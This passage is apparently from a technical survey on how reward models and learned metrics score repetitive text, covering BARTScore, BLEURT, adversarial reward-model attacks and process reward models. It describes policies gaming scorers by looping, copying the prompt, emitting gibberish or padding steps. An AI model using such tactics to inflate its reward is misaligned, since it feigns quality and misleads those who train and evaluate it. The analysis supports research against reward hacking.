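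The explanations suggest different remedies. If a model loops mainly because a step is hard, more capacity or better hints in the training data should help, while a penalty on repeated text might only make the model wander without repeating itself. If the step is easy and the model keeps acting on a slight preference, a higher temperature or training examples of trying new options may be enough.

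## Tests that score repeated text with a fixed reward model

Researchers can test how a reward model scores repetition directly by adding repetition to a text and comparing the scores before and after. The reward model is fixed and no policy is being trained, so only the text changes. The test is needed because knowing why a policy loops is not enough to predict how a reward model will score the loop. The result depends heavily on the reward model's training data.

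### Four ways to make a scorer

Some scorers use the probability that a language model gives to a text. The usual form is the average log-probability per token, which is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. These scorers should favour repetition, because repeated text is predictable. Suppose an answer of $N$ tokens has an average of $a$, and $m$ further tokens have an average of $b$. Adding them changes the score by

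$$\frac{m(b-a)}{N+m}$$

which is positive whenever the added tokens are more predictable than the original ones. The averaging is essential to this effect. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a plain sum would not rise as the text got longer.

Other scorers learn from human judgments that don't cover repetitive text, so repetition could lower their scores, raise them or have no effect. Even when the training data includes repetition, a scorer may not learn to judge it if it appears equally in good and bad examples. In one experiment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), every training text was one pair of letters repeated several times, and an arbitrary ranking of the letter pairs decided which text was better. Both texts in each comparison were repetitive, so a model could learn the ranking without learning anything about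 repetition.

A scorer trained on data where repetition appears mainly in the bad examples should penalize it. A model judge can also be given written instructions to penalize repetition. The marking guide in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts it as a fault when a response restates one conclusion in several sections without adding information, though it allows one closing sentence that restates the answer. The fault includes restatements in new words, which n-gram ratios miss. A scorer whose only training examples of repetition were exact loops might not penalize paraphrases.

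A reward model trained on preferences may learn to give longer answers higher scores, because people often prefer the longer of two answers. Repetition could then raise the score by making the answer longer.

Real reward models can combine several of these influences. Most start as language models trained to predict text and then learn from comparisons in which longer answers often win and loops are rare. This makes it hard to predict whether repetition will raise or lower a particular reward model's score without testing it.

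### Adding copies of the last four tokens

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains the clearest test of likelihood-based scorers. The researchers took 1,000 German–English translations, 100 news summaries and 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, all written by humans, and added $k$ copies of each text's last four-gram. A passage ending "dissensions that occur." continued "dissensions that occur. dissensions that occur." A metric failed if it did not score the repetitive versions below the originals on average.

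One of the metrics, BARTScore, is the average log-probability that the model BART assigns to one text given another. BART can predict the answer from a human reference, the reference from the answer, or the answer from its source. A combined score averages the first two. The "cnn" version was trained on news summaries, and the "para" version was also trained on paraphrases. Perplexities in the table have a minus sign so that higher is better for every score.

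| Scorer and text | Original | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore-cnn, combined, translations | −2.168 | −1.889 | −1.721 | −1.652 |
| BARTScore-para, combined, translations | −1.868 | −1.956 | −1.864 | −1.839 |
| BLEURT, translations | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| BARTScore-cnn, answer from reference, summaries | −2.718 | −2.122 | −1.675 | −1.451 |
| BARTScore-cnn, reference from answer, summaries | −3.249 | −3.246 | −3.251 | −3.252 |
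| BARTScore-cnn, answer from source, summaries | −1.376 | −1.486 | −1.224 | −1.091 |
| GPT-2 perplexity, Wikipedia | −21.81 | −15.48 | −10.70 | −8.08 |
| RoBERTa perplexity, Wikipedia | −2.635 | −2.241 | −2.019 | −1.867 |

The first row supports the prediction for likelihood-based scorers. The score kept rising even with 30 copies, which add 120 tokens of repetition to translations that were mostly one sentence long. Both perplexity scores improved too. RoBERTa predicts each hidden token from the words on both sides, so the problem is not limited to models that predict text from left to right.

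For the summaries, the score rose by 1.27 when BART had to predict the repetitive answer, but barely moved when BART read that answer and had to predict the reference. The combined score rose from −2.984 to −2.351, and all of that rise came from the half that predicts the answer. BART and the texts were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the score rose because repeated text is predictable. The "para" version showed a similar contrast, rising by 1.66 when predicting the answer and 0.07 when predicting the reference.

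In two rows of the table, the score falls at ten copies and then rises above the original's. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a 30-token answer has an average log-probability of −2. The first copy of its last four tokens is unlikely after a complete sentence and averages −4, but every later copy averages −0.5. The score drops to −2.24 after one copy, then rises to −2.05 after two and −1.34 after ten. This fits the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured, in which each repetition makes the next one more likely. A test with few copies can therefore give the opposite result to a test with many.

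BLEURT, which learned from human ratings of translations, passed because it scored the repetitive versions below the originals. But it penalized 30 copies only about half as much as ten. In other tests, He and colleagues required a metric's score to keep falling as they added more errors, and BLEURT would fail that standard. The ratings it learned from probably included few translations with the ending repeated dozens of times. Adding copies beyond ten would raise the score, which may be relevant to Pang and colleagues' training run with BLEURT.

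The metrics that failed the repetition test were the two perplexities and BARTScore. PRISM, another translation metric based on a model's probabilities, is not listed among them, so likelihood-based metrics may not always fail this test.

### Why a reference offers only partial protection

He and colleagues also made 256-token strings by drawing at random from the ten most frequent four-word phrases in Wikipedia text. The strings were meaningless and very repetitive, with a rep-4 of 0.54. Their GPT-2 score was −4.5, far above the −25.6 for human paragraphs. Translation and summary metrics did not overrate similar strings, probably because the strings were unrelated to the source or the reference.

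Comparison with a source or reference can therefore expose an answer that is entirely junk. It works less well on a correct answer followed by a loop, because the correct part still matches. It can also encourage copying. When He and colleagues submitted the entire news article as its own summary, the version of BARTScore that predicts an answer from its source rose from −1.376 to −0.368. The score from UniEval, a metric that asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary, rose from 0.864 to 0.920.

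Repeating a word did not work as well on UniEval. The text "Answer: Yes Yes Yes Yes" contained no information but scored 0.729, lower than the real summaries and higher than human summaries of unrelated articles, which scored 0.563. A sentence that only claimed the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant scored 0.905, so what the text said mattered more here than repetition.

### Adding empty phrases to both answers

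Most current reward models output a learned score instead of a probability, so the BARTScore results may not apply to them. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test that resembles inserting duplicated sentences. They used RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. They added five empty phrases to the end of each prompt and answer, choosing each phrase at random from "and true is true" and "and false is not true", so at least one of the two appeared three or more times in each text.

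The test measured how often ten leading scorers still preferred the better answer. Six of the seven reward models that output a number lost between 2 and 7 percentage points of accuracy. The seventh, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, improved from 71% to 83%, a sign that something irrelevant was affecting its rankings. The other three scorers, language models that judge two answers side by side, lost at most 1 point.

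These results show that the rankings were fairly stable, but not that the scorers penalized the phrases. Both answers received similar additions, so any bonus or penalty common to both would cancel out. A reward model that added five points to both answers for repetition could keep every ranking and pass the test.

In another pair of tests in the same paper, Wu and colleagues first added the comment "# bad" after every line of both Python programs in a comparison, and no scorer's accuracy fell by more than 20 points. They then put "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse one. The comments do nothing when the programs run, but accuracy fell by 35 to 86 points, and for one reward model it dropped from 96% to 10%. The words "good" and "bad" probably caused most of this change, so it is weak evidence about repetition. But it shows that a test that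 makes the same additions to both answers can miss a large effect that appears when the additions differ.

A stronger test would duplicate a sentence in only one answer, or compare each answer's raw score before and after the duplication. Wu and colleagues found that raw scores changed considerably under their alterations taken together, although an ideal scorer would give nearly the same score to texts with the same meaning. A duplicated sentence, however, makes an answer worse and should lower its score.

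### Answers that repeat the prompt

Another approach keeps the reward model fixed but trains a second model to find its mistakes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. The attacking model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

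where $R_1$ is the target reward model, $R_2$ is a second reward model, and $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers. $C$ is a constant that makes failed attacks worth less than successful ones. The attacker therefore earns most when the target scores an answer above average and the second model scores it very low. The weight $\lambda$ was usually well above one, to keep the attacker from finding good answers on which the two models disagreed only slightly.

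The attacker found that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, then one of the top models on RewardBench, could give high scores to answers that simply repeated the prompt. Of the other two targets, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward could reward gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward could reward text without punctuation. Human readers compared a sample of 50 pairs, each made up of an attack on the Skywork model and an ordinary answer that the model had scored lower, and always judged the attack to be worse. The sample was drawn from all the attacks on the model, not only those that repeated the prompt.

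An answer that copies the prompt once, unlike one that loops, can have a rep-n of zero, because rep-n counts only repetition within the answer. A detector has to compare the answer with the prompt to catch this copying. It is unclear why the Skywork model scored copied prompts as it did. It may have learned that good answers share words with the question, or the copied prompts may have been unlike anything in its training data.

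Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 comparisons to a reward model's training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above such an attack, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of attacks and retraining, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one.

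This supports the prediction that training a reward model on bad examples lowers its scores for similar text. It doesn't show that the Skywork model stopped rewarding repeated prompts, because Bukharin and colleagues retrained their own reward models, based on Llama-3.1-8B. They also found that using more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another. A reward model could learn to reject one form of repetition but not repetition in general.

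The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a standard benchmark can fail to show a large difference in how well reward models resist attacks.

Disagreement between reward models may be a better warning. In a separate experiment, Bukharin and colleagues used a large reward model to judge quality and trained two smaller ones that differed only in the random order of their data. On ordinary answers, disagreement between the two smaller models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). On answers from the attacker, the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement usually meant a worse answer. The attacker was looking for bad answers that the two models would score differently, so the correlation could be weaker for ordinary loops. Reward models may also agree on a bad answer because they all make the same mistake.

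Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that optimised repetitive gibberish can outscore good answers on a top-ranked reward model, although random tokens score badly.

### Length as an indirect cause

A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores can reward repetition even if it also penalises it. Suppose a model adds 0.2 points for every 100 tokens and subtracts one point if the answer contains a loop. Adding a 200-token loop to an answer would lower its score by 0.6 points, but adding a 1,000-token loop would raise it by one point. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point lead predicts a 73% chance that people would prefer the answer with the loop.

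Askell and colleagues found that models trained only to rank texts, using large public datasets, transferred poorly to other tasks. Transfer improved when they also trained the models to predict the better text in each pair. They hypothesized that ranking alone encourages a model to rely on simple features such as length and word frequency, but they did not test repeated text.

Reward models do not always score longer answers higher. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports the scores of one reward model, based on Qwen3-32B, for several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The shortest correct answer, "Rome", scored highest. In "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply once "Rome" appeared. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score, which then partly recovered. This is one question with a one-word answer, and length may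 matter more when people expect an explanation. But a score that updates with every token could help test repetitive loops, because it would show whether each new copy of the text raises or lowers the score.

A reward for length does not always produce repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with a hand-written reward for format and length. Repetition was high at the start but fell during the first 15 training steps and stayed low. Because the reward was not a learned scorer, this result provides little evidence about whether preference-trained reward models confuse repetition with useful detail.

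To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, a test needs several longer versions of an answer, each adding the same number of tokens. One version could repeat a paragraph, a second could add a new and useful paragraph, and a third could add a fluent but irrelevant one. If all three score higher than the original by the same amount, length is the likely reason. If only the repeated paragraph raises the score, the increase comes from repetition itself. Comparing only the original and the repeated version cannot separate the two effects.

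Long answers can also exceed a scorer's input limit. Wu and colleagues trained their own reward models on inputs cut off at 2,048 tokens. If a scorer applies the same limit during scoring, a loop that starts after the cut-off doesn't affect the score.

### Would a policy find the pattern?

The human translations with 30 copied endings show how BARTScore scores repetition, but a policy trained with BARTScore as its reward might not learn to repeat itself. It might rarely produce such text, the KL penalty might outweigh any gain in reward, or the policy might find a different exploit first.

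Results from Bukharin and colleagues suggest that ordinary training can miss weaknesses that a deliberate search finds. For comparison with Adv-RM, they trained ordinary policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Human readers counted 20% of the resulting answers as successful attacks on the Skywork model, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. For the two Nemotron models, the figures were 24% and 18%, compared with 83% and 79% for Adv-RM. In the experiment with a large reward model as judge, the overtrained policy often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A high score for repeated text therefore shows that an exploit exists, but not how likely a policy is to learn it during training.

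Conversely, a policy may learn to repeat itself even if repetition earns nothing in a fixed test. *SHUSH* (2026) describes this problem for assistants that comment on a video as it plays. One part of their reward depends on a model judge's score for the latest reply, so four replies with the same score earn no more than one. But the judge may give similar replies different scores. If such replies average 0.5 and the first gets 0.3, another attempt would raise the score on average, so the policy could benefit from trying again even though the judge does not score repetition more highly.

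Training with model judges can either increase or reduce repetition. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports an n-gram repetition score of 11.51 for the starting model, Qwen3-4B. After one form of training with a judge, the score rose to 13.58, but after another, which used pairwise rewards and a training curriculum, it fell to 7.52. The paper attributes such increases to judges that overlook repeated wording. Scoring the same stories with and without the repeated phrases would test that explanation more directly.

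## Training experiments in which repetition was rewarded or punished

Pang and colleagues found that training on a learned score can make a model more or less repetitive. Their translation model repeated itself more as its score rose. Their Sudoku solver seldom repeated a digit where the scorer penalized repetition, but most of its answers were wrong.

### A translation metric with few loops in its data

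Pang and colleagues first trained a small German-to-English translation model (39.5 million parameters) on human translations in the usual way. They then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to raise its score on a compressed version of BLEURT. The average BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5.

They measured repetition as the share of repeated trigrams. Their worked example leaves a text's first three trigrams out of the count, so a ten-token string with a rep-3 of 0.25 scores 0.40. The difference is negligible for a 200-token translation.

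Of the 247,157 human-rated translations in BLEURT's training data, only 58 had more than 40% repeated trigrams, and about one in 10,000 was longer than 180 tokens. Pang and colleagues therefore examined BLEURT's scores for translations of source texts longer than 180 tokens. Over the first 45,000 training steps, translations with more than 40% repeated trigrams had an average score of 42.7, and those with less than 20% averaged 42.3. In human translations of sources this long, about 12% of trigrams are repeated. One of the model's translations, with just under 40% repeated trigrams, starts as a list of fictional foster children and ends by repeating "and then, you know".

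Repetition in the long translations rose along with BLEURT scores. This happened with both methods the researchers tried for setting the baseline, the reference level that training subtracts from each reward, and a large KL penalty did not prevent it.

The two averages are weaker evidence than they seem. They pool 45,000 steps over which both repetition and BLEURT scores rose, so the repetitive translations probably came mostly from later steps, when scores were generally higher. At any given step, BLEURT may have scored repetitive translations somewhat below the others. Even if it scored them the same, that alone would not lead the policy to repeat more.

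Long sources may also have been too rare to teach the policy much. Some stretches of 3,000 steps included only about 140 of them. The policy may have learned habits from short sentences that produced loops in long ones, where the score did little to correct them. So the experiment is good evidence that BLEURT failed to prevent repetition, but weaker evidence that BLEURT caused it.

Poor coverage can also lead to very short text instead of repetition. In another experiment in the same paper, the reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to a set of articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most two tokens, which left little room for a false statement.

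### A puzzle scorer that penalized repetition

A valid Sudoku is a 9-by-9 grid in which no row, column or 3-by-3 block contains the same digit twice. Pang and colleagues wrote grids row by row as strings of 81 digits, gave a small model the first 36 to 80 digits and had it supply the rest. The reward was the probability that the finished grid was valid, as estimated by a classifier trained on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones.

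The last nine digits of a valid grid form its bottom row, so they are all different. Nine random digits are all different only 0.09% of the time ($9!/9^9$), which fits the finding that 99.9% of the invalid examples had a repeat there. A classifier could therefore get nearly every example right by checking only those nine digits. The classifier in this experiment was 99.9% accurate on test grids.

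The table shows how it scored the policy's answers during the first 1,500 steps of training.

| Answer | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine digits | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with a repeat in the last nine digits | 13,053 | 0.670 |

The policy lost about 0.33 points for a repeat in the last nine digits and less than 0.02 for any other mistake. Only 9% of the answers had such a repeat, but 92.8% of the others were invalid. In a similar experiment, a model that had only learned to imitate valid grids completed 74.7% of grids correctly, so the reward probably made this policy much worse at the task.

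The table does not show how much of the low repetition came from the reward. The starting model had learned from valid grids, so it may already have avoided repeats. But the scores show that a reward can penalize repetition and still be easy to exploit, because avoiding repeats earned nearly the full score.

In another version of the puzzle, designed to isolate the coverage problem, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1, whether or not it was valid. The classifier accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. As the policy trained, its average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. This is stronger evidence about coverage than the BLEURT experiment, because the researchers chose exactly what to leave out of the data.

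### Loops from one metric and hotel reviews from another

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models in six language directions to score higher on each of six metrics in turn. The model generated 12 likely translations of each source sentence with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. Training then shifted probability towards the translations that the metric scored highest. The objective had no KL penalty.

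With BARTScore as the reward, the German–English model translated 141 of the 3,003 test sentences as one version of "Mallorca! Mallorca! Mallorca!" and 137 as another. With BLEURT as the reward, the English–German model translated 689 of 3,003 sentences as the same hotel review, and another 386 as a copy that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT gave this review a score of 0.87 when the correct translation was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

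An n-gram ratio would detect only the first of these failures. The hotel review praises the location and the staff, then praises both again in different words, without repeating any word trigram.

Yan and colleagues attribute the two failures to different causes. They suggest that BARTScore gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate, which fits the results of the fixed tests by He and colleagues. The hotel review probably arose because the English–German training corpus contained many similar reviews, which made such sentences easy for the translation model to produce. BLEURT's training data also came from translation corpora, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this is why it scored the review so highly.

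They also trained with only the half of BARTScore that predicts the reference from the translation. The model then learned endings that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score. When He and colleagues added repeated endings to news summaries, this half of the score barely changed. Both results suggest that a policy can learn to produce useless text that neither raises nor lowers the score, although these endings may have raised it slightly.

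Changing the reward was enough to remove the hotel reviews. Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the English–German translations, which is low when many of them are identical. It was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone and 11.55 bits with BLEURT and BERTScore combined. The second figure is the maximum for 3,003 sentences ($\log_2 3003$), so essentially every translation was different. Nothing else in the training procedure changed, so this is good evidence that the BLEURT reward was part of the cause.

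Yan and colleagues found no collapse when they used BLEURT as the reward for translation into English, which seems to conflict with the results of Pang and colleagues. But Yan and colleagues' German–English run reached its highest BLEURT score after 100 steps, whereas Pang and colleagues followed theirs for tens of thousands of steps and looked only at long sources. When the reward was BARTScore, BLEURT scores fell in every language direction, including German to English. BLEURT therefore does not seem to give high scores to text that consists entirely of a loop, even if it gives them to long translations that contain some repetition.

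### How training amplifies a rare pattern

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also shows how training can turn a rare pattern into a common one. To derive it, fix a prompt and write the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

Define a candidate policy and the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

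Solving the first equation for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\rho(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

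Now suppose that loops have probability $q$ under the reference model and score $\Delta$ points more than all other answers, which score the same as one another. The odds of a loop under the best policy are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If $q$ is one in a million and $\Delta$ is 2, the best policy loops about once in 18,000 answers when the penalty $\beta$ is 0.5. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 raises the share of looping answers to 2%, and halving it from there to 0.1 raises the share to 99.8%. Loops make up half of the answers when $\beta$ is about $\Delta / \ln(1/q)$, which is 0.145 here.

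Pang and colleagues observed strong amplification in another Sudoku experiment. They labelled 500 invalid grids as valid among a million training examples, and made those 500 the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier then accepted every full-length invalid grid ending in 7 that they tried. After training, about 85% of the policy's answers ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of correct answers.

If the starting model ended 0.1% of its grids in 7, training multiplied the odds of that ending by about 5,700, which requires $\Delta/\beta$ to be at least 8.6. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, grids ending in 7 would then have to score 0.86 higher than other grids if $\beta = 0.1$, but only 0.09 higher if $\beta = 0.01$. The researchers tried both values and kept whichever setting gave the highest reward.

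By the same formula, the average BLEURT scores explain little of the repetition. The repetitive long translations scored 0.4 points higher on average, or 0.004 if the reward used BLEURT's usual scale of roughly 0 to 1. At a penalty weight of 0.05, which gave the highest BLEURT score, this difference would raise the odds of repetition by only 8%. Either the repetitive translations had a larger advantage in particular cases, or something other than the reward increased the repetition.

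The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. A policy learns only from the answers it samples. A run of 500 steps with 512 answers per step samples 256,000 answers. If the probability of a loop stayed at one in a million per answer, the run would have only a 23% chance of producing one. But the probability changes during training. For example, a policy that first learns to restate a conclusion once or twice may then produce longer repeats much more often.

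### Rewards for every step of a solution

Process reward models score each step of a solution separately, which gives a policy more feedback than one score for the whole answer. This can also let a policy increase its reward by adding extra steps. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the repeat score, compared several of these reward models by training the same starting policy (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) with each one, using the same mathematics problems and training algorithm.

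With a standard process reward model, the reward rose quickly while accuracy on test problems fell. The answers grew very long, and their repeat scores came close to the maximum. The same happened with PQM, a method that learns to rank the steps within a solution. One answer about an arithmetic sequence ended by repeating "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" and then just "Let". In another, about how many residents own certain items, the model got stuck finding the values of an unrelated function.

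Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this kind of failure on adding up the step scores. The usual method defines a step's value as the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so the total can keep growing as the answer gets longer. If every restatement earned 0.5 points, 20 of them would add 10 points. Their method, PURE, instead uses the lowest score among the current and later steps. An extra step can lower this minimum but never raise it, so padding an answer doesn't increase a step's value.

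With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25. At step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5 before training. With the minimum score, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3. Cheng and colleagues found that the model exploited summed scores without looping. It wrote out a plan for solving the problem, with sensible headings, but never did the calculation.

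Zhang and colleagues changed the meaning of the step scores instead. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), trains a model to estimate $h(t)$, the probability that a solution first goes wrong at step $t$ if every earlier step was sound. The reward for a step is $r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$. Over a solution of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - h(t)\big)$$

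The product is the estimated probability that the solution never goes wrong. No step can receive a reward above zero, so adding a step cannot raise the total. If the model gave each of 100 repeated steps a 1% chance of being the first error, together they would lower the estimated probability of success by 63%. But if it gave each repeated step a 0% chance, the loop would not lower the total.

The policy trained with CRM did not become repetitive. It solved 77.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard benchmark, compared with 71.6% with the standard process reward model and 72.0% with PQM. Because only the reward changed, this comparison is better evidence about the cause of repetition than a single run would be. However, the three rewards have different scales and the KL penalty had the same weight of 0.001 throughout, so the penalty was weaker relative to some rewards than to others. With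 a weight this small, even a tiny scoring error can matter. The one-in-a-million loop from the earlier example would need a lead of only 0.014 points to make up half of the best policy's answers.

The sign of the step rewards does not explain all the results either. When Zhang and colleagues used $1 - h(t)$ as the reward, without the logarithm, the answers became much shorter, even though every step earned a positive reward, which should have encouraged longer answers. Answers also became shorter when the researchers took the logarithm of the scores from the standard process reward model or PQM. It is unclear why all three variants failed by shortening the answers.

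Cheng and colleagues also saw answers shrink. With the minimum as the only reward, the policy began to exploit the process reward model at about training step 270. It learned to write "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score does not reflect that no solution follows. In another run, an unsuitable baseline penalized answers with more steps. The policy then left out the blank lines that separate steps, so that the whole answer counted as one step.

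### Repetitive answers that counted as correct

Errors can also come from sources other than a learned reward model. In one of their PURE runs, Cheng and colleagues combined process rewards with a point that a program awarded when the model's final answer matched the known one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 1.0, gave the process rewards double weight and limited answers to 8,192 tokens.

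An answer counted as highly repetitive if a measure based on matching suffixes exceeded 0.2. Up to step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training went well. At step 361, the program marked highly repetitive answers as correct for the first time. Some of these ran to the length limit; the model had presumably given the right answer before it began to loop. By step 365, no more than five model updates later, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply.

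Cheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding repetitive answers caused the collapse. The timing supports this, because repetition did no obvious harm while it was confined to wrong answers. But the correctness point was available on only about 800 of the 8,000 problems, the ones with a known answer, so an average step would have included about 51 answers out of 512 that could earn it. Over five steps, that is roughly 250 answers, and only some of them were both repetitive and correct.

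The researchers tested their explanation by giving repetitive correct answers zero points instead of one. This did not help much. They report that the policy learned to repeat itself with near-synonyms, which the suffix measure could not detect. That may be what happened, but it could also be that the process rewards were driving the repetition and the correctness point mattered little. Process rewards applied to every problem, and in this run they had twice their normal weight.

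Cheng and colleagues think the process reward model failed to penalize the loops because its training data contained none. The data came from PRM800K, in which people marked individual steps of mathematics solutions as correct or incorrect. A true statement remains true when repeated, so a model trained only to judge whether steps are correct may not penalize the repetition.

The loops may also have been a symptom of the collapse. A few bad updates can damage a policy so that it both loops and gives wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues note that models often repeat themselves endlessly after training collapses, and in this run repetition kept rising until step 380. Saving the model at every step from 355 to 365 and scoring its answers with both rewards would help show whether repetitive answers received higher rewards than the others before accuracy fell.

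### Repetition without a scoring error

Reinforcement learning can make a policy more repetitive even if the scorer never gives loops too high a score. Training often makes a policy more predictable because it concentrates probability on the kinds of answers that have earned high rewards. When the policy loses most of its variety, researchers call this entropy collapse. If training squared the odds between the most likely token and each alternative, sampling from the new policy at $T = 1$ would be the same as sampling from the old one at $T = 0.5$. Loops could then become more common for the same reasons as at low temperature. Penalizing loops in the reward would work against this.

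The experiments in *Rubric Curriculum RL* show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Its model, trained to write short stories, became more repetitive when trained on a judge's rubric scores but less repetitive with the paper's own method. In ordinary rubric training, the judge scores each story from 0 to 1 against the whole rubric, a list of criteria for a good story. This score rose steadily during training until it was close to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently win more comparisons against the starting model's stories.

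The paper's own method uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge compares each story with the others written for the same prompt, one criterion at a time, and the reward is the share of comparisons that the story wins:

$$R(o_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} y_{i \succ j}$$

Here $G$ is the number of stories, and $y_{i \succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers story $i$ to story $j$ and 0 otherwise. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

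The two methods differed in entropy as well as repetition. On one writing benchmark, the paper lists an entropy ratio of 0.73 for the ordinary rubric and 0.93 for its own method, apparently relative to the starting model. The ordinary rubric may have produced more repetition because the judge overlooked it, because the policy lost variety, or both. The comparison cannot isolate any one cause, because the methods also differ in whether the judge compares stories or scores them individually, and in whether the criteria change during training.

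Researchers could run more informative tests. One is to raise the trained policy's sampling temperature until its entropy matches the starting model's. If the extra repetition disappeared, lost entropy would be the likely cause. Another test is to compare the scores of repetitive and non-repetitive answers to the same prompt at the same training step, which would avoid the problem with the pooled BLEURT averages. A third is to train with the same settings but assign the rewards to answers at random. The rewards would then carry no information about the text, so any rise in repetition would have to come from the training process.

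Entropy collapse alone is a poor explanation for the repetition that Zhang and colleagues observed, because the policy trained with CRM had the same starting point and settings but did not loop. They plotted reward, length, repetition and accuracy but not entropy, so their results don't rule out that the standard reward model made the policy lose entropy faster.

The evidence against BARTScore is stronger. The "Mallorca!" strings were unrelated to the sentences the model was translating, and most of the other metrics did not cause collapse under the same training procedure. BARTScore also gave higher scores to repeated text when no policy was being trained, so a scoring error is by far the most likely explanation for those loops.

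## How temperature changes what a reward model has to score

As the temperature rises, the text a reward model scores contains fewer loops and, eventually, more nonsense. The average score can therefore change even if the reward model scores each kind of text as before. Whether the average rises or falls depends partly on how the reward model scores loops, so average scores at different temperatures are hard to interpret without a count of the loops.

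### The average score as a mixture

Let $q(T)$ be the share of answers that loop at temperature $T$, and let $s_L$ and $s_R$ be the average scores of the loops and of the rest. The overall average is

$$M(T) = q(T)\,s_L(T) + \big(1-q(T)\big)\,s_R(T)$$

This holds for any scorer, because it only splits an average into two groups. The table gives an invented example in which 30% of answers loop at temperature zero, as they did for OpenThinker3-1.5B. Ordinary answers score 0 and incoherent ones score −1.

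| Temperature | Loops | Incoherent answers | Average if loops score −1 | Average if loops score +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0% | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 20% | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Between $T = 0$ and $T = 1$, the average score rises with one reward model and falls with the other, although both score the same answers. The average falls because the second model gave higher scores to loops, but someone who saw only that average might think the model was rewarding the careful style of low-temperature answers.

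Ordinary answers also change with temperature. Stories may become livelier, for example, and calculations less reliable. Going from temperature 1 to temperature 2 (here just labels for any two settings), the average changes by

$$M_2 - M_1 = (q_2-q_1)(s_{L,1}-s_{R,1}) + q_2(s_{L,2}-s_{L,1}) + (1-q_2)(s_{R,2}-s_{R,1})$$

The term with $q_2 - q_1$ is the effect of the change in looping, and the other terms come from changes within each kind of text. To calculate them, researchers have to label every answer as a loop or not and average each group's scores separately. They should also compare answers to the same prompt. Models loop more on hard problems, where their other answers are probably worse too, so a low average score for loops could partly reflect the problems' difficulty.

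### Scores measured at several temperatures

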